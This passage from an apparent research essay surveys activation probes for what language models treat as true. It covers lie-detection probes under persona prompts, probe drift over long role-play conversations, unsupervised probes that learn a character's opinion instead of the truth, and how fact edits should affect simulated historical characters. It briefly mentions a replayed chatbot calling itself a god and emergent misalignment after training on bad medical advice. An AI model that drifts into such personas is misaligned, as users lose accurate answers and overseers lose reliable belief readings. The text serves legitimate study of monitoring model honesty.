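These results still call for caution because the paired answers differ in tone as well as truth, and a probe could partly rely on tone. In one example, the assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" for the Moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist calls the hoax obvious. Performance was also weaker for fictional characters, at 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On a Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the Nora and bracket tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared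 a persona prompt, so some other factor must have distorted its score. The Nora test is also easy in one respect, because a model can read that Nora has a strange view of arithmetic without acting as though the view were true.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements outside any conversation, as was done for the probe in the table's first row, so these results bear on the earlier ones. The probe in the table read layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe did no better than chance on ordinary chat messages at layers 24 to 30 but scored 0.92 at layer 56, so their figures from layer 56 are more trustworthy than those from layer 30.

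### What happens over a longer conversation?

A one-line persona prompt followed by one question is a mild test. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a probe's readings through several turns, mostly using a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. They supplied both "yes" and "no" as answers to each question and recorded the activations at that word. Then they calculated a margin:

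margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means the probe scores the factual answers higher overall. If the factual answer to one question scores 2 and the false one −1, that question contributes 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2.

In a warm-up experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the assistant gave two reversed answers. The margin for unrelated science questions became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was detecting the expected answer rather than the factual one, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. Von Klinski and colleagues took almost the same precaution with their new probe.

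The precaution wasn't enough. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margins for general science questions stayed positive, but those for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

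The model had not written these conversations, which suggests that reading a role in the turns attributed to it was enough to cause the reversal. A conversation about consciousness that it helped write had a similar effect. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and barely appeared in a 4-billion-parameter model.

In another script, two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues consider this better evidence of role-play than of changing beliefs, and I think the speed of the switching supports them. The switching also means that a reading of "factual" may describe the current speaker's position. Stories had much less effect. The readings hardly changed after the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, so telling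 a story and playing a part seem to differ inside the network too.

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and their new probe never averaged below 0.900 on any of their three models. The two studies therefore reached different results on the same model despite similar precautions. They used different questions and read the activations at different words, but the main reason may be the length of the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues note that their tests don't cover drift over long conversations. Nobody has yet run the new probe on the chakra conversation, so we can say that the default answer is readable under short persona prompts, but not that it stays readable throughout a long role-play.

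### Alice's opinion

All but a few of the probes so far learned from examples that people had marked as true or false. That is a problem if we want to know what a model believes about questions whose answers people don't know. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search to avoid labels. It looks for a probe that treats a statement and its negation as opposites and is confident about which is right. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that these two conditions don't single out knowledge.

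The method gives each question a "yes" version and a "no" version. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's scores for the two, it minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the blog's answer would be yes. If p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two scores is always 0. A probe that tracks the blog's opinion therefore gets the same perfect result as one that tracks the truth. Which one the method finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

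Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a random opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. The prompt encouraged this by calling Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion a good predictor of the next word. In a subtler version, the prompt described her general attitude without giving her answers. According to *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the paper, this Alice was an anti-capitalist who always answered wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. Nearly half the probes learned her answers about companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

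Newer methods have not solved the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, with a character agreeing with one of them at random. They tested several methods that used no labels and others that used labels from easier questions. None performed reliably across their datasets, and performance fell most when a misleading feature was most prominent. Labels help, but the training examples also need to include cases where the speaker is wrong.

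### What should an edit do to an engineer of 1910?

Suppose a bridge closes for repairs and reopens in 2026, and a developer edits a model to include the news. The assistant should now report the reopening. A simulated engineer from 1910 should be puzzled by a question about it. He shouldn't know that the bridge reopened, and he shouldn't deny it either, because a denial would also require a view about 2026.

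A different edit corrects the record of what the engineer believed, and it should change only the simulated engineer's answers and reports of his beliefs. Newly found letters show he believed the bridge's piers stood on rock. Later drilling had already shown that they stand on gravel. The simulated engineer should now say rock. The assistant should still say gravel, unless someone asks what the engineer believed, in which case it should say rock.

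Whether an edit should change a historical character's answers depends on whether the character was in a position to know the edited fact. If a developer corrects the bridge's opening date from 1904 to 1911, the engineer's answers have to change too, because in 1910 he would be working on a bridge that wasn't open yet.

A simple formula gives numerical targets. Let c be the model's own credence in a claim, a the probability that the character knew the truth about it, and g the probability that he would assert the claim if he didn't. Then

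P(character asserts the claim) = a × c + (1 − a) × g

For the claim that the bridge was open in 1910, let a = 0.95 and g = 0.5. If the corrected date lowers c from 0.9 to 0.1, the probability that the engineer calls the bridge open should fall from 0.88 to 0.12. For the reopening in 2026, a = 0, so changes in c should not affect his answer. The letters about the piers show that he was wrong, so they set a to 0 and raise g for "rock" to nearly 1, without changing c.

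| Edit | Assistant on the bridge | Engineer on the bridge | Assistant on what the engineer believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened in 2026 | Changes | No change | No change |
| It first opened in 1911, not 1904 | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The engineer thought the piers stood on rock | No change | Changes | Changes |

An experimenter could ask all three kinds of question before and after each edit. Indirect questions would be a stricter test than direct ones. If the engineer is asked how long the bridge will last and mentions a closure in the 2020s, the model has given the engineer knowledge that no one had in 1910. Other speakers would serve as controls. A journalist writing in 2027 should know about the reopening, and a second engineer of 1910 should not automatically share the first one's mistake about the piers.

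The baseline matters because characters already know things they shouldn't, even without an edit. *ANIMASK* (2026) audited characters in simulated stories for leaks of knowledge. At the first interview, the number of characters with leaks ranged from 6 of 74 with Gemini to 11 of 75 with Qwen, or roughly 8% to 15%. An engineer who mentions the reopening after an edit may therefore be showing this general weakness rather than a fault in the edit. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) distinguishes errors about things a character knows from material wholly beyond the character's knowledge. The engineer should correct someone who misstates the number of piers, but shouldn't understand a remark about inspecting them by drone.

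Probes on the model's activations could test the same edits. After an edit adds the news of the reopening, a probe for the model's default view should classify the reopening as true even while the model speaks as the engineer, because the model still has the information, but a probe for what the engineer would endorse should not. If both probes changed, the edit would have wrongly added the news to the engineer's beliefs as the model represents them. If neither changed, the model might only have learned to repeat the news when it speaks as the assistant.

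Emergent misalignment is a reason to also test claims that have nothing to do with bridges. Training on bad medical advice changed how models represented the Holocaust, so an edit might also change what sort of speaker the assistant is, and we would miss this if we tested only the bridge and its neighbours.

### Changing the questioner instead of the speaker

No published study seems to have edited a fact in a model and then tested whether the edit changed the answers of the right characters. The closest work varies the person asking, while the model answers as itself. *WikiBigEdit* (2025), a test of repeated edits based on Wikidata, rewrites its questions in the voices of a weary detective, a pirate and others. A model should give a pirate the same answer as anyone else, so this tests whether an edit survives unusual wording. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) has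 GPT-4 play a user who questions an edited model over several turns. For example, after an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, GPT-4 asks about related facts and then asks about his sport again to see whether the model has reverted.

In existing experiments, models given a persona by prompting or finetuning largely still represented later facts as true, so a proper test would probably find that a model prompted to speak as the engineer still represents the news of the reopening as true. An indirect question might bring it out. Character training might keep the news out of his answers more reliably, since it made models deny modern facts. But it changed the model's parameters more, so a developer who used it to correct the engineer's belief about the piers would need to remove his prompt afterwards and check what the ordinary assistant says the piers stand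 on.
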